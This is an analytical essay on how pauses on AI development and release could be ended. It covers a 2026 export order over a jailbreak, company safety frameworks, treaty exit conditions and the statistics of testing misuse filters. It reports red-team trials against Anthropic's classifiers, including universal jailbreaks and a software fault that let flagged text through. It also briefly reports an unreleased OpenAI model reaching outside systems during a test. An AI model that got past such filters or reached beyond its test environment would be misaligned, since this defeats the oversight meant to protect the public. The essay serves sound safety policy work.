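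Accounts differ on what the government wanted. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to patch Fable 5 or withdraw it, and that Amodei had declined. Anthropic disputed this, Wheatley reports. The formal demand, however, was a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, that required a licence before Anthropic could provide either model to any foreign person, including its own employees, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

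The US government's letter directing Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The statement mentions no test the company could pass to have the order lifted. Anthropic objected to the order's implied standard of recalling a model over a narrow jailbreak. It argued that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to some such jailbreak, so applying the standard to everybody would stop nearly all new releases. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns.

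Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. The company says it stops Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, at the cost of blocking more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also made several promises to the government:

- earlier access to new models and their safeguards, so that officials can test both before release
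- prompt warning of serious jailbreaks
- staff and computing power for joint research
- work towards a common security standard for the industry

On 26 June the government restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. Lutnick wrote that the talks had brought "significant progress", and cited the company's commitment to work on protocols for assessing the security of AI models. Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the controls ended on 30 June, after the Commerce Department had reviewed the national security concerns. The order had lasted 18 days. Customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

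Nobody had announced the 99% figure as an exit criterion, and it covers only one technique. Blocking that technique may not have removed much danger, because every other model Anthropic tried on the same task could write the same exploit code, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic also reports that US government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined the safeguards from before and after the change and considered both extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the model did not go from failing a test to passing it. The promises probably did more than the classifier to end the pause.

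Almost all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to present the jailbreak as trivial. The government did not publish its own case, which might look stronger in full. Rasser takes no position on whether the jailbreak was serious, but complains that unvalidated claims by private companies decided the outcome. That complaint applies to both Amazon's report and Anthropic's reply.

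Anthropic has since proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, a common way to score jailbreaks. It would rate how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion. A shared scale would have given the two sides specific criteria to argue about in June. They had none, and *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the settlement as a "fragile truce".

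### Anthropic's halt on general release

Five months later, on 30 November 2026, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had "recently" and voluntarily paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Johnson quotes Amodei's explanation that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

Amodei attached no number to that standard and named no outside judge. The more sensible reading of his condition is that the classifiers have to reach a standard that Anthropic has set for itself and can change, although any improvement to them would satisfy the literal wording. The company could publish a figure, since it published one for Amazon's technique in June. It might reasonably worry that attackers would learn from an exact target how often to expect success, or that engineers would tune the classifiers to the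 test, but it could still let somebody else confirm the result.

Johnson reports that Anthropic has given outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, employee-level access. They are well placed to see whether the classifiers have improved, but Amodei did not make ending the halt depend on their agreement. Anthropic has held a model back before. According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, Amodei said in October that the company had kept Mythos from release for four months.

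The halt on releases is separate from the six-week training delay that Amodei announced in the same essay, though some news coverage confused the two. The headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, refers to release, but the article is about training. The delay applies to the pretraining of a model that does not yet exist. According to the paragraph reproduced in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, the delay is mainly meant to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Misuse classifiers are a separate matter. Anthropic could start training in January with its releases still on hold, or release a finished model in December while the training delay continued.

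Lifland estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because other research continues, and adds that this estimate is probably a little low. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural break and would use its computers for later stages of training instead, which outsiders cannot easily check.

Commercial pressure is the most likely reason for a voluntary halt to end early. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but one morning's trading is a poor guide to how investors will feel after several months without a new product.

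### The cases compared

In the table, a pause counts as reimposed if somebody later halted the same kind of work, even for a different reason. The cases are too few and too different to show that measurable conditions make a pause less likely to return. Conditions are also easiest to measure when people already understand the fault, as engineers came to understand MCAS. A fault that people understand is more likely to stay fixed, whatever condition was set for ending the pause.

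| Pause | Length | Measurable condition? | Independent judge? | Reimposed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | 23 months | No | No, mainly the researchers and their funder | Locally, in Cambridge, 1976–77 |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014–17 | 38 months | No, adoption of a policy | Partly, with outside advice but a decision by the funding department | Yes, in May 2025 |
| Gain-of-function funding, from 2025 | Passed its 120-day target without a new policy | No, adoption of a policy | No, the White House writes the policy | Is itself a renewal |
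| 737 MAX grounding, 2019–20 | 20 months | Mostly, a list of repairs and tests | Largely, though the FAA had approved the original design | Briefly for the MAX 9 in 2024, over a different fault |
| 737 production cap, from 2024 | 21 months to the first increase | Partly, six measures without published pass marks | Yes, the FAA, relying partly on Boeing's data | No, the FAA raised the cap but kept one |
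| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | 18 days | None published | Partly, government testers checked the fix but officials negotiated the end | No |
| Anthropic's halt on general release, 2026 | Still in force on 30 November | No | No | Has not ended |

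## Conditions proposed for ending an AI pause

Several researchers and companies have tried to specify in advance what would end a pause on AI. A useful test for all their proposals is whether two honest assessors could look at the same evidence and disagree about whether the condition had been met. If they could, the answer depends partly on who does the assessing, and anyone who wants a particular answer can look for an assessor likely to give it. A condition can also pass this test and still be useless. For example, assessors would agree on whether a fixed date such as 1 March had arrived, but its arrival wouldn't show that AI was ready to deploy.

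### Treaties without an exit test

Finke began by surveying the ending provisions of existing treaties on nuclear, biological and naval weapons, the climate and the ozone layer. None gives criteria for ending the treaty altogether. They mainly deal with a state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

The 1991 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union to cut their nuclear arsenals was to run for 15 years, but either side could withdraw with six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardized its supreme interests. The 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles had no end date but allowed withdrawal on the same grounds, and the United States left it in 2002. Governments can disagree in good faith about withdrawal clauses. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many other members still don't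 recognize that it has left.

The lack of exit criteria is not very surprising. A treaty on nuclear warheads can continue without them because nobody expects warheads to become safe over time. A pause on AI is meant to allow time for work that makes the pause unnecessary, so somebody has to judge when that work is done.

### Four tests and seven kinds of condition

Finke grades possible conditions on four properties:

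- Accuracy means that the condition holds only when people have dealt with the risks, even if companies or governments try to force or block it for their own reasons.
- Verifiability means that nobody can reasonably dispute whether the condition holds, and that every signatory trusts the evidence.
- Preservation of sovereignty means that a state has a plausible way out if its view of AI changes.
- Precedent means that earlier treaties have used a similar condition successfully.

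| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No harmful incidents involving AI | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single worldwide AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| No condition at all | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed end date | Low | Medium | High | High |
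| Withdrawal over extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Conditions to be written later | No grade | High | No grade | Medium |

Finke ranks accuracy as the most important property, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. For this ranking, Finke assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and also expect large economic gains from it. Less worried governments would probably care more about keeping their freedom to leave.

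The grades are Finke's own judgements, and some are open to question. An absence of incidents gets a high grade for verifiability, although Finke notes that it can be unclear whether the AI system, its user or its maker caused a harm. One tracker counted 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. Two honest assessors could disagree about whether a fraud counts if a chatbot only corrected the fraudster's spelling. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also cause incidents on purpose. A few years without incidents under the limits would be weak evidence about what might happen after they were lifted.

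### Why preparedness is accurate but hard to verify

Finke uses "preparedness" to mean everything that reduces the risks from AI, including safety research and society's ability to cope with more cyberattacks or sudden unemployment. Preparedness is the only condition with a high grade for accuracy, because it concerns the dangers directly, while a date or a new organization is only a proxy for them. It gets a medium grade for verifiability because there is no agreed way to tell when the world is prepared enough.

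Governments could ask a council of experts to estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the agreement. (As written, Finke's rule would end the agreement if the agreement substantially lowered the risk, which is presumably a mistake.) Honest experts would give very different estimates. Governments might also reject the council's estimates because they worry more about unemployment than extinction, or because they are more or less cautious than the council.

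The council could instead judge narrower achievements, such as a mathematical proof that an AI system will not produce certain harmful outputs. A computer can check a proof, so two assessors should agree on whether it is valid. They could still disagree about whether it proves the right thing. For example, a proof that a model never gives out a recipe for any toxin on a list doesn't cover toxins missing from the list.

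Another option is to require a capable model whose outputs researchers can fully explain by the concepts it uses internally. Finke acknowledges that this goal has no agreed, precise definition, and assessors could easily disagree about what counts as a full explanation. Finke also suggests requiring each government to submit a report on how it would handle advanced AI. It would be easy to verify that governments had submitted their reports, but the plans in them might not work. The high and medium grades therefore cover very different conditions.

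### Five years to write the conditions

Finke recommends a five-year agreement during which a new organization would propose conditions for ending the pause. The conditions would cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes in society, and would need the signatories' approval. If the signatories could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could also withdraw with four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

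The notice period is based on how long it takes to build a data centre for frontier AI, which was about four months for the fastest one completed. A signatory that saw an outside country start building one could give notice and be free of the limits by the time the data centre was finished. If no outside country had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

It is easy to verify that five years have passed, but honest assessors might well disagree about whether the conditions the organization writes have been met. Finke's preferred option has no grade for accuracy or verifiability, presumably because its conditions don't exist yet. It also has a bargaining problem, because a government that wants the agreement to end can reject every proposed condition and then refuse the extension. Finke wants the signatories to set the conditions together so that the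 conditions are neither too lax nor too strict, and suggests letting a smaller group decide if unanimity looks unlikely.

These conditions assume an agreement that limits the computing power developers may use to train a model. Relaxing the agreement would mean raising the limit, probably in several steps. Companies could still release models while the limit was in place, and those models would keep improving as data and algorithms improved. The four tests would apply equally to a pause on release. The notice period would not, because it is based on the time it takes to build a data centre, and a rival with a finished model could release it within hours.

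### A halt until superintelligence is safe

Finke's assumption about computing power comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute is a nonprofit that thinks superintelligence built with current methods would probably lead to human extinction. Under the draft agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, and would have to approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴, so the ban would cover models already in use when they wrote the draft.

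The halt would last for as long as it took to solve the critical problems in making superintelligence safe, potentially decades. Finke quotes three of its conditions for ending:

- an "established consensus about the efficacy of ASI-alignment methods", where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence
- "strong misuse and proliferation controls"
- a "globally-monitored AI development project that proceeds with due caution"

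The draft is much more exact about what the halt forbids than about what would end it. Two inspectors with full access to a data centre should count nearly the same number of calculations, but they could disagree about whether a consensus is "established", controls are "strong" or caution is "due". Controls are probably the easiest of these to assess, because Finke suggests judging them by how well they prevent incidents with existing technology. Consensus looks much harder. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Researchers who disagree this much about the size of the problem are unlikely to agree soon that it has been solved.

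*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), an earlier research agenda from the same institute, proposes halting both development and deployment until the field has "justified confidence" that progress can resume without catastrophic risk. The word "justified" helps because it makes evidence necessary, but assessors could read the same evidence and disagree about whether it justified confidence, or how much. The agenda catalogues about 400 research questions, so it is reasonable for it to state a goal here and leave the test to later work.

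Vague conditions may suit people who think that ending a halt too early could kill everyone, because any doubt prolongs the halt. But vague conditions also give less worried governments a good reason not to sign.

### Safeguards that match capabilities

Finke thinks a restriction aimed directly at dangerous abilities might not need a separate condition for relaxing it. Many AI companies already have rules of this kind. A company sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it thinks a model needs stronger safeguards, and holds back any model that reaches it until those safeguards are in place. For the water-utility model, the rule might be that if it can write working attacks on utility software, it stays off the market until its filter stops 99 of 100 attacks, so the same rule would start and end the pause. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares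 12 companies' policies, lists conditions for halting deployment among their shared elements.

Honest assessors can disagree about whether the model has reached the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. The companies' documents mostly let them decide both questions themselves.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets the simplest condition. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches its "High" threshold until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development. The Decoder reported that a group of OpenAI leaders recommends what to do, but management makes the final decision.

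Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 similarly allows general release of a model that has reached a critical level only after an internal body judges the argument for its safety adequate. Meta's framework of February 2025 called for Meta to withhold a "high" risk model until safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate", and to stop developing a "critical" risk model if Meta could not reduce the risk. Neither framework gives numerical thresholds for these terms that would settle a disagreement between two assessors.

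OpenAI loosened its rule in April 2025, saying it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to Fortune (2025). The Decoder adds that OpenAI may do this only if overall risk does not rise. Even so, OpenAI could now resume a release in response to a competitor's, without having made its own model any safer.

In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a test. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company was strengthening its safeguards and preparing a new version of its framework. It was therefore rewriting the standard that would help decide when such work could continue. There may have been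 good reasons for the changes, but an outsider would have had trouble telling whether they improved the standard or just made it more convenient for the company.

### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the policy version that took effect in February 2026, reports that Anthropic dropped this commitment but did not lower any existing safeguard. A later update clarified that the company can still pause whenever it thinks it should, as it did when it halted general release in November 2026.

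Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) explains the change as a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the industry. At each threshold, the recommendations call for a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. The policy concedes that one actor's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

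Anthropic's one remaining promise to delay applies if it has a "highly capable" model, or will have one very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then hold back development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The delay can also end if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so a rival's progress could end the pause without making Anthropic's model any safer.

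A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research. The doubling is hard to measure because assessors would have to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help. Anthropic (2026) had similar trouble in February with an earlier threshold for automated research. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

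*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' policies in December 2025 against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, the most important figure for an exit test.

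Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing, and that it was unclear who had the final say. Some commitments had weakened over time without a clear explanation. The scores measure what companies promise in their documents, so a company could behave better or worse than its score. Anthropic's 34% is for a policy it replaced two months later. Under the new version, Anthropic publishes more about risk but no longer promises the pause, so its score could have risen or fallen.

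### Amodei's principles and waiting periods

In November 2026 Amodei proposed five principles for US legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control over the pace of frontier development. The last would put the companies' rule into law by letting the government block the training or deployment of a model that reached certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved correspondingly. A legal rule would stop a company from relaxing its own standard when a competitor caught up, but assessors could disagree about the meaning of "correspondingly" as much as about OpenAI's "sufficiently".

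The speed limit concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build the next generation of models. Amodei suggests an initial waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which developers could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the abilities of future ones. A government agency could lengthen this period substantially. Anthropic will try a shorter version by itself, covering the first 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". Häggström (2026) quotes this promise in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

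Assessors could disagree about whether a model is advanced enough to trigger the two-week pause, and perhaps about when training finished, since developers often keep adjusting a model. Once they agree on the start date, the end date is settled. But the promise shares the weakness of every fixed date, because day 15 does not depend on any test result. Evaluators could use the two weeks to look for problems, but Anthropic would have to decide separately how to respond to any they found.

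Lifland estimates that a 60 to 90 day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that a 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks if Anthropic kept the rule throughout. Both figures are medians from a model with wide uncertainty. Häggström, who wants companies to stop outright, calculates that the 14-day wait would add only 84 days even over six more generations of models. Lifland is more positive and values the practice Anthropic would get with such a rule.

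### Whether a safe exit takes many years

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Lifland writes for, doubts that any test of individual models can be used to decide when to go ahead. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) criticizes rules that let a company deploy a model once outside auditors accept its safety case, a structured argument that the model will not cause harm or escape control. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. On this view, auditors would have to make judgements without a principled basis while under heavy pressure to approve, and companies would carry on as before with the auditors' approval.

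Westover also points out that a company can create danger without deploying anything, for example if someone steals its methods. As a stopgap, Westover would restrict AI research directly, perhaps by banning the use of any model less than six months old for that research or by capping the computing power used for it. Auditors could check these limits more easily than a safety case, but the limits don't determine when they should be lifted. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay runaway AI progress by about a year. They think that is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to set up a more durable arrangement.

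Lifland's main objection to Amodei is about how long a slowdown would need to last. Lifland thinks safety would need many years of slowdown, and wants a deal with China for that reason. Even if AI speeds up the research, Lifland does not think researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to make superintelligent AI safe.

Amodei thinks developers can make the risks "very small" "with the right choices". On this view, the danger depends on how carefully a company trains its models, how well it can inspect their internal workings, what safeguards it adds and whether it will hold a model back. Amodei also favours coordination with China, so the disagreement is about how much depends on that coordination. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts his optimism about the risks more than he argues for it. The criticism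 is fair, though Lifland's "many years" is also a matter of judgement.

Informed people can disagree about how close a condition is to being met, as Amodei and Lifland do, although running Anthropic may influence Amodei's view. If the condition for ending a pause were high confidence that superintelligence is safe, Amodei might consider that condition met years before Lifland did.

They disagree more about superintelligence than they need to about releasing a particular model. Mowshowitz, who shares many of Lifland's worries, accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from their economic and social effects. A pause on releasing the water-utility model could therefore end when its filter works, without waiting for a treaty. But sales of that model would help pay for the next one, so releases that each passed a sensible test could still speed up the development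 Lifland wants to stop.

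## Writing a criterion that can be measured

A developer that wants to release the water-utility model once its filter "works" must define that word so that two honest assessors would apply it the same way. Several engineers have adapted readiness levels to AI for similar reasons. Their scales contain useful rules, but none has a track record as a test for whether to release a dangerous model.

### Readiness scales for AI

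*Technology Readiness Levels for AI & ML* (Lavin and Renard, 2020) sets out ten levels for machine learning, from 0 for brainstorming to 9 for a deployed system that engineers monitor. The levels apply to a model, a data pipeline or a piece of software, and a whole system has the level of its least mature part. Each level ends in a review, where reviewers pass the technology, list the remaining work or send the technology back to an earlier level. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (2021), a fuller version of the scheme, also considers what data a team needs at each level.

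Projects must pass the reviews to advance, but Lavin and Renard don't compare projects that used the reviews with projects that didn't. Their evidence is one worked example, software that adjusts solar panels during the day. It was at level 7 when it behaved stably in 98.8% of simulated scenarios. That is probably good enough for solar panels, because a badly angled panel only wastes some electricity, but a misuse filter at the same level that failed in 1.2% of attempts could allow far more damage.

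Browne and Bailey (2025) discuss AI in military combat systems in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*. They point out that an AI model can reach level 7 and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They would therefore add five gates: the system follows its commanders' intent, test results justify confidence in it, somebody oversees it, its data suit the task, and its operators know how to use it. Commanders could still field a system that failed one of these if the need was urgent, but they would know about the failure. Browne and Bailey argue that current tools make such an assessment feasible, but they don't carry one out, and they cover only narrow applications such as target recognition.

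Human readiness levels score whether a system suits the people who will use and maintain it. Yalim and Handley (2025), in *Application of the Human Readiness Levels to AI Intensive Systems*, attach two exit criteria to each of the nine levels, one technical and one social. To leave level 7, for example, hypothetical software that ranks repair jobs would have to perform well on live maintenance records, and the maintenance staff would have to be able to work with it in real conditions. Yalim and Handley acknowledge that the framework still lacks robust evidence of its effects and may need fundamental rethinking for models that generate text.

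The newest of these scales rates prompts, the written instructions that a company gives a model. *Prompt Readiness Levels (PRL)* (Guinard, 2026) scores a prompt from 0 to 100 on reliability, robustness to messy input, safety and compliance, record-keeping, and cost. To reach a level, the prompt needs a high enough overall score and a minimum score on each dimension. Guinard's example scores 68 overall, where level 4 requires 65, and 62 on safety, where the minimum is 60. With a safety score of 55, it would miss level 4 however high its other scores were. The minimums keep a high average from hiding a serious weakness, but Guinard reports no trial and leaves open how to set the thresholds.

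Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026), in *RAIL*, merged three earlier frameworks into a single scale and had a panel of AI models apply it to written descriptions of research projects. They tested it on graduate theses, not on deployment decisions. The scale lowers a project's level if the description reveals a gap, such as doubtful rights to the data, but not if the description omits the issue. This is reasonable for a thesis, because the author may not have thought to mention it. An exit criterion for a pause needs to lower the score when information is missing, because otherwise a developer could improve its score by leaving out a bad result.

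### Scoring the safeguard instead of the model

The water-utility model would score 9 on the ordinary technology scale once customers were using it successfully, however much harm some of them did with it. Vasquez and colleagues describe case studies where commercially mature systems at level 9 scored as low as 1 on a scale that accounted for risks specific to AI. Both scores can be right because the first scale measures whether the product works and the second measures whether people can rely on it.

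What has to be ready is the safeguard, but a safeguard has no readiness level in the abstract. Assessors can score it only for a particular model, use and attacker:

- A filter that was adequate for a weak model may not be for a strong one, because the few answers that get through are more useful to an attacker.
- A filter's record in one use, such as chat, does not carry over to another, such as running code.
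- A filter that stops a bored teenager may not stop a government's hacking unit.

G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, already grades its safeguards partly by the kind of attacker they should resist. Stelling and colleagues quote its four "deployment mitigation levels". Safeguards at level 3 should resist sophisticated attempts to misuse a model, and those at level 4 should resist concerted attempts with support from state programmes. These levels are close to a readiness scale for safeguards, and a company could build on them. But the definitions don't include the number of attempts a safeguard must survive, so assessors could easily disagree about whether a filter had reached level 3.

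The manufacturing scale also requires the developer to be able to produce good filters repeatedly, and each filter to hold at full traffic. Suppose a developer retrains its filter every month, and each version has a 5% chance of a serious new weakness. The chance of at least one such version in a year is about 46%. Even 12 sound versions in a row are compatible with a true rate of bad versions as high as 22%. The developer therefore has to test every version, at least against all the attacks that have worked before.

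Full traffic matters because a filter uses computing power on every request. If the filter slows down at the busiest hour, the system must either make customers wait or let answers out unchecked. A test with a few hundred requests at a quiet time would not reveal which it does. Assessors should run the test at peak load and confirm that the system withholds an answer whenever the filter fails to respond.

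### The parts of a criterion

UK AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, offers developers a step-by-step plan for assessing safeguards and a template to fill in. A condition for ending a pause needs similar detail, and it has to be specific enough that a developer can fail it. A usable criterion has eight parts:

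- Claim: what the safeguard prevents, and whom it has to stop.
- Model and version: the exact model, safeguard and settings that the developer will release.
- Conditions of use: who may use the model, in which languages, for how long and with what tools.
- Measure: what the testers count, and how they decide doubtful cases.
- Threshold: the value that separates a pass from a fail.
- Statistical confidence: how strongly the results must support the conclusion that the true value meets the threshold.
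- Evidence required: the records that the developer must hand over, including failed tests.
- Expiry: the date or event after which the result no longer counts.

The rule that the filter must stop 99 of 100 attacks in an agreed test contains only a measure and a threshold. It doesn't specify who writes the attacks, which version of the filter is tested or how long a pass remains valid. Expiry is easy to forget because it matters only after the release has been decided. UK AISI recommends that developers plan regular reassessments and justify why the safeguards will continue to meet their requirements.

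### How many tests are enough

A filter that stops 99 of 100 attacks has an observed failure rate of 1%, but its true rate could be nearly 5%, because 100 tests are too few to tell the difference. Even a perfect score leaves some doubt. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually set the upper bound at the value of *p* that would make a perfect score only 5% likely:

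(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

By the "rule of three", the true failure rate could still be about 3% after 100 tests with no failures. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the developer needs about 300,000 tests without a failure. If one test fails, the number of tests needed rises to about 474,000.

A failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would still produce about 100 failures in ten million requests like those in the test. Whether that is acceptable depends on what a failure does, since 100 rude answers would hardly matter but 100 working attacks on water utilities could be a disaster.

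The rule also assumes that the developer runs the test once. A filter whose true rate is exactly 1 in 100,000 has a 5% chance of passing. If the developer makes trivial changes and repeats the test 20 times, the chance of at least one pass is about 64%. The criterion therefore has to require the developer to report the results of failed tests as well.

Attackers who adapt cause a worse problem, because they break the assumption that the tests are independent. Suppose a developer's filter blocks all 300,000 test prompts from a large collection, but a method outside the collection gets past it. An attacker who finds that method after a week can use it again the next day and succeed nearly every time, as can anyone who reads about it online. For those people the filter's failure rate is close to 100%, even though the test result was accurate for the collection. Repeated tests can also mislead,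 because a thousand variations on one failed attack provide little more evidence than a single test.

When people adapt their attacks, it makes more sense to count testers than prompts, and to record how long each tester takes to find a method that works repeatedly. Testers who work separately are closer to being independent than prompts are, though they may have read the same advice.

### The 2025 misuse-filter trial

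Finke suggests that a treaty could relax its limits once a sufficiently capable system passed a test like the 3,000-hour attack on a safeguarded system. Finke credits that trial to Zou and colleagues, but researchers at Anthropic ran it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter with two classifiers, one that checks requests and one that checks answers as the model writes them.

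Sharma and colleagues gave testers ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten. They invited 405 people, and about 183 actively took part. The researchers estimated from usage logs that testers spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

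The testers submitted 113 reports. None answered all ten questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail an unprotected model would give. Under a stricter standard that required detail similar to the unprotected model's, the best report answered five questions, and the best tester answered six across several reports.

The filter also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic could not have sold a product with it. Sharma and colleagues built a later version that raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by about 24%. This version blocked more than 95% of automated attacks, but the testers had not attacked it, so the strongest evidence of security came from the earlier, unusable filter. A criterion that names the version and limits wrongful refusals would prevent a developer from combining the first filter's security results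 with the second's low refusal rate.

Sharma and colleagues also found that the most successful reports in the trial mostly exploited the grading instead of defeating the filter. One apparent universal jailbreak depended on a software fault that let some text through after the filter had flagged it. They rightly didn't count this as a failure of the classifiers, but a customer would still have received the text. An exit test should therefore score the whole product rather than the classifiers alone.

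Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, objected to the goal of a single universal jailbreak, because a method that answers only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues argue that a non-expert building a weapon needs reliable help with nearly every step. If each of ten steps independently had a 60% chance of a full answer, the chance of getting all ten would be about 0.6%. This is a fair reason to care most about universal methods when a weapon takes many steps to build. The argument applies poorly to the water-utility model, where one working piece of attack code may be enough, so Willison's objection is stronger there.

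In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to break the system. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page about the trial, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. The system held for five days. On the sixth and seventh days, four people got detailed answers to all eight questions, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be universal and another to be borderline. Finke reports instead that the successes came within five days and covered all ten of the earlier test cases. The two tests used different questions and probably different versions of the filter, so they don't show that one system passed and then failed.

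By the rule of three, zero successes among 183 testers is compatible with a true success rate as high as about 1.6% per tester, so the first result should not have been taken as proof. At that rate, five or six of the 339 public participants would be expected to succeed. The actual number was one or four, depending on how strictly one counts, which is consistent with the first result.

Anthropic notes that the public test was in some ways easier than a real attack. Participants could see at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, and the company did not update the filter during the week. But real attackers can take longer than a week and have no reason to report what they find.

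Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested later Anthropic filters and reported failures per query. They counted a method as a serious failure if it got past the filter on more than five of eight questions. Testers found 13 such methods in 695,000 queries against an older design (about 19 per million) and two in 226,000 against a newer one (about 9 per million). If the two designs were equally strong, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the newer one about one time in four.

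A cheaper third design had five serious failures in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate as the second, although testers found them in less time on average. No tester in the paid programme found a method that got detailed answers to all eight questions, but experts outside the programme then found universal methods using automated tools and a lot of effort. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody got full answers to all eight questions from the final design, which flagged only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. This is progress on both security and usefulness, but the outside experts' success against the third design is a reason to include experts with automated tools in testing before calling a filter ready.

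### A draft criterion for misuse filters

This draft and the two that follow are illustrations with invented numbers. A real criterion would need better reasons for each number.

| Part | Illustrative text |
|---|---|
| Claim | The filter stops a professional hacker without state support from getting working attack code for utility control software within 100 hours |
| Model and version | Water-utility model 1.0 with filter 3.2, at the settings customers will have |
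| Conditions of use | Chat and programming interface, in every language the model supports, without tools for running code |
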